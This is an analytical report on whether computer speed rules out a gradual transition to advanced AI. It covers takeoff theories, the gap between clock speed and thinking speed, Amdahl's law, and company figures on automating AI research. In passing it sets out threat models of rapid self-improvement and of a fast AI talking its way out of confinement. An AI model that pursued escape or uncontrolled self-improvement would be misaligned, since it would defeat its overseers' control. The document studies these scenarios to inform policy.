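# Does the Speed of Computers Rule Out a Gradual Transition to Advanced AI?

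## The claim that fast computers leave no time to adapt

Societies mostly adapt to new technology in stages. People begin to use it, something goes wrong, and courts, regulators and firms adjust their rules before the next version arrives. Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) doubt that this can work for systems far more capable than humans, often because computers are so fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* says that a modern AI processor runs at about a billion basic cycles a second (its clock speed), while the connections between brain cells fire at most about a hundred times a second, but it calls the comparison misleading. People who argue from speed expect such fast machines to improve themselves and transform the world too suddenly for society to adapt in steps, a belief this report calls the no-gradualism assumption.

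Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Computers run much faster than brains.
2. So a machine with human-level abilities will think much faster than a person.
3. So AI systems will do AI research faster than people do, and AI will improve ever more quickly.
4. So the world outside the computer will change faster too.
5. So law and society will be unable to adapt in stages.

Each "so" introduces a separate claim, which could be false even if the others are true. A machine might think quickly but still spend most of its time waiting for slow experiments. It might be excellent at AI research, yet hospitals and farms might change little for a decade. Few authors set out the whole chain. Different people argued for different steps over some sixty years, often for reasons that have little to do with clock speed.

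### Where the steps come from

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of step 3 in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good's premise is about ability rather than speed, so a machine that worked at a human pace but had better ideas would satisfy it.

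The version that does depend on speed came twenty years later. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of these ideas, credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and that human-level AI takes over the design of processors. Each doubling then makes the AI designers faster, so the next doubling takes less time. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out an example. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would become infinite after four years.

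Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range in a fairly short time. His formal argument, however, concludes only that AI far beyond human ability will follow human-level AI "soon after", absent disasters or deliberate prevention. He lets "soon after" mean within decades, so a reader could accept the argument and still think that legislatures will have time to adapt.

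Yudkowsky soon disowned the literal reading of his series. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a mailing-list reply to criticism from the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument" for it. He acknowledged that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would hold forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as the people they replaced. He remained confident in the conclusion, and expected the decisive change between an hour and a year after a machine of more than human scientific ability existed, so refuting the series does little to undermine his view.

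The boldest statement of step 4 is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, while humans can run "what if" scenarios in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would produce a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Yet Vinge had doubts about raw speed. He called a sped-up human-like mind "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He did think that speed alone could defeat attempts to lock an AI up, because a prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly would eventually talk his way out.

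His reason for expecting law to fail also differed from the one in step 5. He wrote that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument is about competition, so it would apply just as well to a technology that took fifty years to mature.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was relying mainly on self-improvement. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest, wealth grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and wealth rises exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would similarly feed its gains back into further gains, and he expected this process either to fizzle out or to explode. It would stay on a human timescale only if diminishing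 returns had exactly the right strength, a narrow "keyhole" that he thought an AI was unlikely to pass through. One reader commented on the essay that m can take any value and that the equation contains no dividing line between fast and slow, so everything depends on an estimate of m, which the essay did not supply. That seems right about the equation, although Yudkowsky had said that his prediction was qualitative.

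In that essay, Yudkowsky called better hardware "in some ways the least interesting factor", but he still gave clock speed a role. He argued that computers had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make them think, so a working theory of AI could suddenly move high-grade thought "into computer time". This is step 2, with the added claim that the change could be sudden. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they estimate that existing hardware could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain does. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also includes the question of how much slow tools for sensing and handling the physical world would hold back a faster thinker.

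The last two steps appear together in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought. It lists decisions that a burst of AI-driven progress would force on the world, such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. Forethought says the time available would be far shorter than human institutions are used to, with no room by default for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The words "by default" matter because Forethought offers this as a reason to prepare in advance, whereas the strong form of the no-gradualism assumption leaves preparation out.

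### Takeoff, and what it measures

In much of this debate, "takeoff" means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The standard categories come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and gives humanity enough time to adapt. A moderate one takes months or years. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, and the outcome then depends on preparations people have already made.

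Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he didn't rule out a slow one. He reasoned that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expected the effort to increase as the AI itself began to contribute, and thought the difficulty might fall. Faster chips, more money, or more copies of the system would all add to the effort.

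By definition, a takeoff is a speeding up of an AI's level of intelligence, but the term is easily misread as describing change in the world. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, traces the confusion to the word "explosion", which suggests a nuclear chain reaction and mass disruption. Sarma also argues that a fast takeoff would disrupt society less than a slow one, since a much more intelligent system would act with more information and skill. As he acknowledges, this second claim holds only if the designers have given the system the right goals, and whether they can do so is a large part of what people worry about. The point about definitions doesn't depend on that condition, so step 4 would still need an argument even if a takeoff lasted a single day.

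Surveys suggest that AI researchers expect a wide gap between machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for the first milestone and 2116, sixty-nine years later, for the second. The dates deserve little trust, because changes in the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years and forecasts have been moving earlier. But such changes in wording are too small to explain a gap of sixty-nine years, which means that the typical respondent did not regard step 4 as automatic.

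### Three meanings of "gradual"

A development can be gradual because it follows a smooth curve, because it takes decades, or because institutions have time to observe each stage and respond before the next. People often argue for one of these senses and then draw a conclusion about another. Law and policy depend on having time to respond, so "gradual development" is best kept for progress that leaves that time.

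Taken purely as arithmetic, Yudkowsky's doubling series shows how a smooth process can leave no time to adapt. At each doubling, the machines' speed relative to a human is 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. That gives 2 after two years, 4 after three, and 8 after three and a half. The curve has no jump before year four. But if a legislature needs one year to pass a law and bring it into force, and it starts at year three, the machines pass a thousand times human speed about a day and a half before the law takes effect.

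Conversely, a sudden laboratory discovery might take fifteen years to reach ordinary firms, which could give regulators enough time to keep up.

Calendar time is also an unreliable guide, because a takeoff that this literature calls "slow" can be very quick. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, suggests that a slow takeoff might bring economic growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further. An economy doubles in a little over seven years at 10 per cent growth and in under three at 30 per cent, which is less than the usual term of a parliament. CeSIA sees the main advantage of a slow takeoff as time to adapt and to correct safety measures that turn out badly. Whether three years per doubling is enough depends on the institution that has to adapt.

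People in the industry tend to stress that the transition is smooth. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Even if he is right that the change is smooth, a government would still need to know how fast it is.

### Warning time and response time

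Whether an institution can keep up with a change depends on its warning time and its response time. Warning time runs from the first usable sign of the change to the harm or disruption it causes. Response time is how long the institution needs to notice the change, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Development is gradual, in the sense that matters for law, if warning time is at least as long as response time at each stage.

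Machine speed affects warning time less directly than step 5 implies. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* agreed that events would one day move too fast for humans, but observed that if the explosion can't begin until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, the years leading up to that point would serve as a warning, perhaps for decades. That warning may not be "usable", however. Vinge expected plenty of symptoms in advance, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, but still thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. Such signs can justify general preparation, but an official could not learn the date from them, or much about which rule to change first.

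An institution's response time depends on factors other than the speed of AI progress, many of them mundane. An agency that reviews AI once a year can take twelve months to notice a change. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend closer monitoring with triggers agreed in advance. Their examples of triggers include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Having a plan ready when a trigger occurs removes much of the delay between noticing a change and acting on it. So step 5 can fail even if step 4 holds, because an institution that has decided beforehand how to respond may keep pace with rapid change.

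### The opposite belief

Flaws in the five-step argument do not show that AI development must be gradual, and people who believe this need separate evidence. Even if clock speed implied nothing about the pace of AI, there would be other reasons to expect sudden change. A new software idea might produce a jump, or a company might set a million copies of a good system to work at once. Yudkowsky also took the small genetic distance between chimpanzees and humans as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which ability rises sharply.

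According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, argued for a gradual transition because he thought the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would make others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. This history is evidence about how technology has spread, but it includes very few cases, and in all of them the inventors were human, which AI might change.

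Chess offers more measurable evidence. A post from CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, shows that the playing strength of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. But the post measures strength in Elo points, where a lead of 100 points means an expected 64 per cent of wins, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so someone who played the program every year, and whose own strength stayed the same, would see its odds of winning grow exponentially.

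Steady progress can be dangerous, too. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even in a slow takeoff with good defensive technology, people would have to solve hard problems about AI's goals early on. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that many small steps, each with a small chance of disaster, are not necessarily safer than one leap. A hundred independent steps with a 1 per cent risk each carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The essay still expects engineers who move in small steps to catch more of the dangers, because each new system differs less from the ones they already understand. To do that, they need time to study each system before they build the next.

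## From computer clock speed to speed of thought

The speed argument starts by comparing processor cycles with the firing of neurons, or nerve cells. A processor that runs two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron that fires two hundred times a second. If machine thought were faster than human thought by the same ratio, an AI could do a day's worth of human thinking in under a hundredth of a second.

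Yudkowsky has used a more cautious figure, a factor of one million, and the result is still startling. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds, and through more than 19,000 years in a week. Bostrom's version, which appears in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), features a whole brain emulation, meaning software that copies a brain in enough detail to think as it does. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and it would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be nearer.)

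These examples illustrate what the speedup would mean if it were real. The ratio of cycles to firings is poor evidence for the speedup, because neither a cycle nor a firing is a thought. The speed that matters for law and society is thinking speed, or how quickly a system completes a piece of mental work compared with a person.

The ratio of computer clock speed to neuron firing rate depends heavily on which neurons one counts. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of only 0.1 to 2 firings a second for an average neuron. The estimate is this low partly because experimenters tend to miss the many neurons that hardly fire at all. Using the average instead of the maximum would raise the ratio to between one billion and twenty billion, but it would be odd to conclude that machines can think a hundred times faster than anyone had supposed.

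Firing rates are also a bad guide to how fast people think. In the game Twenty Questions, each well-chosen yes-or-no question yields one bit of information, and twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million. Because the person choosing the item needs only a few seconds, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human thought runs at ten bits a second or less. Nobody could have worked out that rate from the number of neurons involved, which is in the billions.

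How fast a machine could think depends on how many clock cycles a thought takes. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on how the world would seem to a fast mind, assumes that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand cycles. At billions of cycles a second, such a mind would experience a year every thirty seconds. If a thought took a million cycles, it would need more than eight hours to experience a year.

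Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They start from the premise that transistors switch ten million times faster than neurons fire, then suppose that reproducing one firing takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. That leaves the factor of 10,000 given in the book. They think a thousand is generous, since biological computation tends to happen in parallel rather than in long sequences. But they offer the figure to illustrate what physics allows, and it covers only the signal a neuron sends, not the computation that determines whether it sends one. Their hypothetical machine would also have much of the brain's working built permanently into its circuits. Nobody has built such a machine, and today's AI systems work quite differently.

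### How a language model spends its cycles

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can't pick the hundredth token before the ninety-ninth, because the probabilities for the hundredth depend on the ninety-ninth.

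Each token also requires a long sequence of calculations, because the data passes through about a hundred layers and each layer works on the results of the previous one. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, from January 2024, estimates how long this takes. Each layer involves at least two multiplications of matrices (large tables of numbers), done in sequence. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, because of delays in fetching data and starting the calculation. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. Two hundred of those in a row take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second for any one piece of text. Operators can go faster if they accept some inefficiency or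 buy different chips.

Much of the delay comes from moving data. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and each takes up two bytes, the hardware has to read 200 gigabytes from memory for every token. If the memory delivers three terabytes a second, the reading alone takes 67 milliseconds, and most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle meanwhile. Operators shorten the wait by spreading the model over several chips. They also use each reading of the parameters to serve many users at once, which greatly increases the total output but doesn't finish any one user's answer sooner.

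A chip that runs at 2 GHz (two billion cycles a second) and produces 100 tokens a second spends 20 million cycles on each token. A person talking at a typical 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second. The machine is therefore roughly thirty times faster than the speaker, whereas the original ratio suggested ten million times. At a thousand tokens a second, it would be about three hundred times faster.

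Even this comparison measures the speed of talking, which can differ from the speed of thinking. Many models now write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens of working take five minutes. That is slow for a problem a person could solve at once, but very fast for one that would take a person a week. Higher quality also takes more time. Erdil points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 took longer per token than the weaker GPT-3.5 but still thought faster on any nontrivial task.

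Computers' speed advantage over people varies enormously from task to task. Erdil estimates that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit numbers, and about twenty times faster than a fast typist at writing text. At some tasks computers have been slower. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Erdil says that programs on ordinary computers of the time could reach that level only if they had orders of magnitude more time than their human opponents.

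The chess example offers little support for a gradual transition, though. The computing power a machine needs to match the best humans at a task tends to fall steeply, so a machine may quickly go from much slower than people to much faster. Erdil sees some truth in this, but he doesn't think it has much to do with how quickly machines perform each step.

He also makes the stronger claim that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He puts the brain's computing capacity at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, close to that of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the computation needed for each token at between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations. A brain would then have enough capacity to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. One reader objected that the figure for the brain describes its internal activity, and that some other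 process might produce the same thoughts with far less computation. A simpler objection is that no brain produces a thousand words a second. Capacity is a sensible measure of how much thinking a chip can do in total, but a regulator with a deadline needs to know how long one piece of work will take. By that measure, another reader put language models at ten to a hundred times human speed on tasks that both can do.

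### More chips instead of faster ones

For several decades, processors kept getting faster relative to neurons. Engineers made transistors smaller, and smaller transistors could switch faster at a lower voltage, so a given area of chip produced about as much heat as before. This stopped working in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off, so manufacturers could no longer keep cutting the voltage, and without those cuts a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Desktop processors came close to 4 GHz around 2004 and have gained comparatively little speed since. One of Erdil's readers says physical limits start to matter at about 5 GHz.

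Manufacturers put the extra transistors into more processing units instead. The H100 runs at less than 2 GHz, slower than a good 2004 desktop processor, but it carries out hundreds of thousands of multiplications per cycle. AI companies then link thousands of these chips together. This also changes how to read Yudkowsky's 1996 doubling series, which relied on faster machine designers rather than more of them. Computing power has kept growing since 1996, but mostly in a form that lets AI companies train bigger models and run more copies of them.

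A million copies of a mind can do as much work as one mind running a million times faster, but only if the work can be divided. Suppose a chemist has a million candidate molecules to assess, and each takes an hour. The million copies finish in an hour, and so does the single fast mind. Now suppose a mathematician has a proof with a thousand steps, each of which takes an hour and requires the result of the previous one. The fast mind finishes in 3.6 seconds. The million copies take a thousand hours, about six weeks, because only one of them can work at a time.

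Anders Sandberg (2018) states this distinction in general terms in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. A computation has T steps in total and a critical path of C steps, which is the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. More processors can bring the time down towards C but never below it, so the greatest possible speedup is T divided by C. Amdahl's law, a standard formula for the gain from extra processors, rests on this limit. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 steps on one processor, but enough processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on. Sandberg gives the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity as an example of a problem that is hard to speed up this way, because each position depends on the positions a moment earlier.

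The length of a real problem's critical path is rarely obvious, and a clever reformulation can shorten it. Sandberg mentions a class of logic puzzles that is thought to have no efficient general solution, but which engineers routinely solve when designing circuits because the cases they meet in practice are easier than the worst ones. In speculative decoding, a small, fast language model predicts the next several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which makes the seemingly serial task of generating text partly parallel. Copies can also try different approaches to the same problem. If nine out of ten approaches are dead ends, ten copies may find the good one much sooner than a single mind that tries them in turn. Copies may therefore help with more than routine work, though a million of them aren't equivalent to a millionfold speedup.

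### How much faster machines could become

Physics allows computers to be much faster than they are now. A component made of ordinary matter starts to break up if it changes state more than about 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, because each change then takes more energy than breaking the chemical bonds that hold it together. Sandberg estimates that current computers are about 100,000 times slower than that limit. The ultimate limit for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre is about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, but the matter in it would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so this limit isn't useful for predicting what people will build.

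Very fast computers also have to be very small. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. At the chemical limit, a cycle would last 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds, in which light travels only 300 nanometres, less than the length of a typical bacterium. Parts further apart than that can't exchange signals within a cycle. Signals have little room to get faster, since those in optical fibres already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. A mind that filled a building could spend most of its time waiting for signals to cross it, however fast its components were.

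Sandberg cites an estimate that better algorithms have brought 50 to 100 per cent as much improvement as better hardware. For example, the fast Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, cut the work for N data points from about N² steps to about N log N, so a million points take about twenty million steps instead of a trillion. He says such gains are hard to forecast because predicting an insight is often as hard as having it. He also forecasts how much further operations per second per dollar will rise, with a median of about 20 orders of magnitude and a 95 per cent chance of at least a factor of 100,000. But this is a forecast of price, and cheaper computing can make it affordable to run more copies of an AI without making any copy faster.

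One of Erdil's readers, an engineer who works on AI chips, sketched a way to use plentiful silicon to increase serial speed. Today's chips reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model. The engineer proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, so a whole layer could finish in about ten cycles. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the design would take around 300,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and by the engineer's calculation it could run up to a million times faster than a brain.

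Erdil replied that a single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits would cover two square kilometres, and that light would take so long to cross it that the clock could run at only about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer suggested thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but Erdil noted that the delay between them would have much the same effect. The objection seems to rule out the full millionfold speedup at that size, but not a very large one. If each of a hundred layers had to wait for one crossing, the machine could still produce 3,000 tokens a second, about a thousand times the rate of human speech. Cost may be the more serious obstacle. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because its owner could earn more by using the same silicon to serve many users at lower speeds.

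Groq and Cerebras have gone part of the way by designing chips for very short delays between tokens. In *llms can be faster*, Gwern concedes that both companies seem far behind the makers of ordinary graphics chips, but values their demonstrations because they help people imagine an AI that is no smarter than a person but much faster. Gwern argues more broadly that no law of nature ties a human-level AI to the speed of human thought, and that the rate at which a chatbot streams its answers shouldn't be taken as an upper limit. That is right, but the argument covers only what hardware could do, not how much of that speed people will pay for.

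### Whether faster computing is faster thinking

So far the discussion has assumed that a machine that computes faster also thinks faster. In *AI's New Promise*, the philosophers Proudfoot and Copeland (2012) give some reasons to doubt this. They are responding to supporters of uploading human minds into computers, who list the ability to "think a thousand times faster" among its attractions. Proudfoot and Copeland reply that nobody knows which details of a brain a simulation would have to copy, or whether the brain's activity is the kind of computation that a digital computer can reproduce. They add that even a perfect simulation of a brain might not amount to a mind.

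They don't apply these doubts to speed, but if thinking isn't a form of computing, a computer that runs ten thousand times faster might still not think at all. This is a serious problem for the story of the emulation and the teacup, which depends on a copied brain having experiences.

The objection has less force against AI that doesn't copy a brain. Developers built language models without scanning neurons, and the models do useful work. If a program drafts a sound contract in a minute, it will change how law firms operate, whether or not it has a mind. For law and policy, one can measure how long the finished work takes without settling that philosophical question. But the work has to be as good as a person's, and extra speed doesn't guarantee that, as Vinge's example of a sped-up dog illustrates.

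Someone can reject the ten-million figure and still defend the speed argument. One of Erdil's readers agreed that dividing clock speed by firing rate was the wrong calculation, but still thought that AI would eventually think and act at least ten to a hundred times faster than a person. The reader imagined an AI founding a company. It would look up tax law, write job advertisements, shortlist offices and redesign the product after early complaints, doing each task as well as a good human founder and ten to a hundred times faster. The reader allowed that this might take decades. Erdil answered that he would probably agree if the claim was that some system with enough computing power could do any given task that fast. He expected the speed to come from better software and more parallel computation rather than from quick individual steps.

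A speedup of ten or a hundred times is far smaller than one of ten million, but it would still make an AI system much faster than most institutions. At ten times human speed, a year's work takes about five weeks, and at a hundred times it takes less than four days. In the year a parliament might spend passing a law, a system working at a hundred times human speed could do a century's worth of one person's work.

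A modest speedup can also matter a lot if it takes a machine past a threshold. Sandberg gives the example of cars. People plan a journey in minutes, so once navigation systems could do it in about a minute, making them faster was merely convenient. But driving requires decisions within seconds. Sandberg says that computers became fast enough for this around 2006, and that cars could then drive themselves in natural surroundings for the first time.

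The reader who imagined the AI founder made one exception, for work that involves waiting for other people, and it is a large one. For example, an AI that writes a job advertisement in ten seconds still has to wait for someone to apply.

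## Whether faster machine work speeds up AI research

Much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to finish, new models to train and chips to arrive. Somebody also has to decide what to try next. A machine that writes code a million times faster than a person doesn't by itself make any of this faster.

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier as a limit on parallel computing, shows how much the delays matter. Suppose that a share p of a job, measured by the time it used to take, becomes s times faster while the rest stays as it was. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

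S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90 per cent of AI research speeds up a millionfold, p is 0.9, s is 1,000,000 and S is 9.9999, so research as a whole goes just under ten times faster. In a project that used to take ten months, nine months of work shrink to about 24 seconds, but the remaining month of work still takes a month. That month is the bottleneck, the part that limits the pace of the whole project. Most of the benefit comes from the first modest speedup. If the fast part became only ten times faster, the project would already go 5.3 times faster, and a further factor of 100,000 would less than double its pace.

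Step 3 of the speed argument is therefore weak if it rests on speed alone. But p rises whenever AI takes over another task. When p is 95 per cent, the ceiling on S is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as having two effects. It gets more research work out of each unit of computing power, which roughly corresponds to raising s, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, which roughly corresponds to raising p. Once s is large, nearly all further gains have to come from raising p, so whether AI can do the last few kinds of research task matters more than how fast it does the others.

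### What AI companies report about their own research

Two leading companies have published figures on how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first set in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality.

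In March 2026 the company also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then in internal use, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, citing research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, suggesting that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Amdahl's law provides a rough check on these two numbers. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, while everything else stayed the same, total output would rise only 1.8 times. For faster coding alone to produce a fourfold gain, coding must have taken 86 per cent of the researcher's time. So either Claude helps with much more than coding, which Anthropic's other evidence supports, or the respondents overestimated the gain.

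The most dramatic figure comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs. Unlike much research, the test also has a fixed goal and a quick, clear measure of success.

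Anthropic has already run into the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law predicts. Its engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a new constraint. The company has responded in part by having an AI reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. People or other tools would still have had to catch the rest.

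OpenAI's figures are for coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with some independence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, often with several agents working at once. The figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean that the agents did three days' worth of a researcher's work.

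The agents also needed a lot of help. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so the increase can't be credited entirely to the agents.

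*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include researchers from both companies, reports a later Anthropic figure that comes closer to measuring p. The share of research and development (R&D) work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If that share reflects working time, and nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 1.35. The actual cap is higher because Claude also helps people with the other 74 per cent. Since Claude's share grew by 25 percentage points in five months, the remaining human work might not hold research back for long.

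### Which delays AI can shorten

Human judgement is a bottleneck that better AI could remove by making the judgements itself. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions, deliberately chosen because the researcher had gone wrong by taking a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

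Anthropic argues that the highest kind of judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI without much originality could still speed up most of the work. This argument is plausible for the next year or two, but less so over a longer period, when progress might depend on one of those rare ideas.

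Experiments are harder to speed up, because they use computing power as well as thought. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest several ways to get more out of the same chips. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model, the same chips can run more experiments.

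Training runs for the most capable models can take three months or more. Better algorithms can help here too, but any efficiency gain used to finish sooner can't also be used to train a more capable model. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten for a more capable model. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months, since 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8. At 90 per cent, the limit is 20 months.

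Nothing guarantees that the ratio will hold, as with Yudkowsky's doubling series. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress, and that it is unclear how much such workarounds would help.

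Computing hardware changes most slowly, because new chips depend on factories that take years to build. AI can help design chips, and robots might eventually build the factories, so hardware has feedback loops of its own. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the probability that each loop would produce accelerating progress once AI has fully automated the work involved, assuming that people don't slow it down. The estimates are about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip design and other chip technology, and 80 per cent for chip production.

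Chip production, the loop most likely to accelerate, therefore also takes the longest to start. It needs robots that can do all the work of building chip factories. An AI company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, so concerns about a sudden change apply mainly to software.

### When progress feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes a single speedup, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. If this happens without any growth in human labour or computing hardware, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

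In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when this would happen. Their main tool is elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.5 per cent more grain, the elasticity is 0.5.

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much training computation to reach the same capability. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. Past progress can make further progress easier by providing better tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas. The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A measures the net effect. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below one, so steady growth has required more and more research effort.

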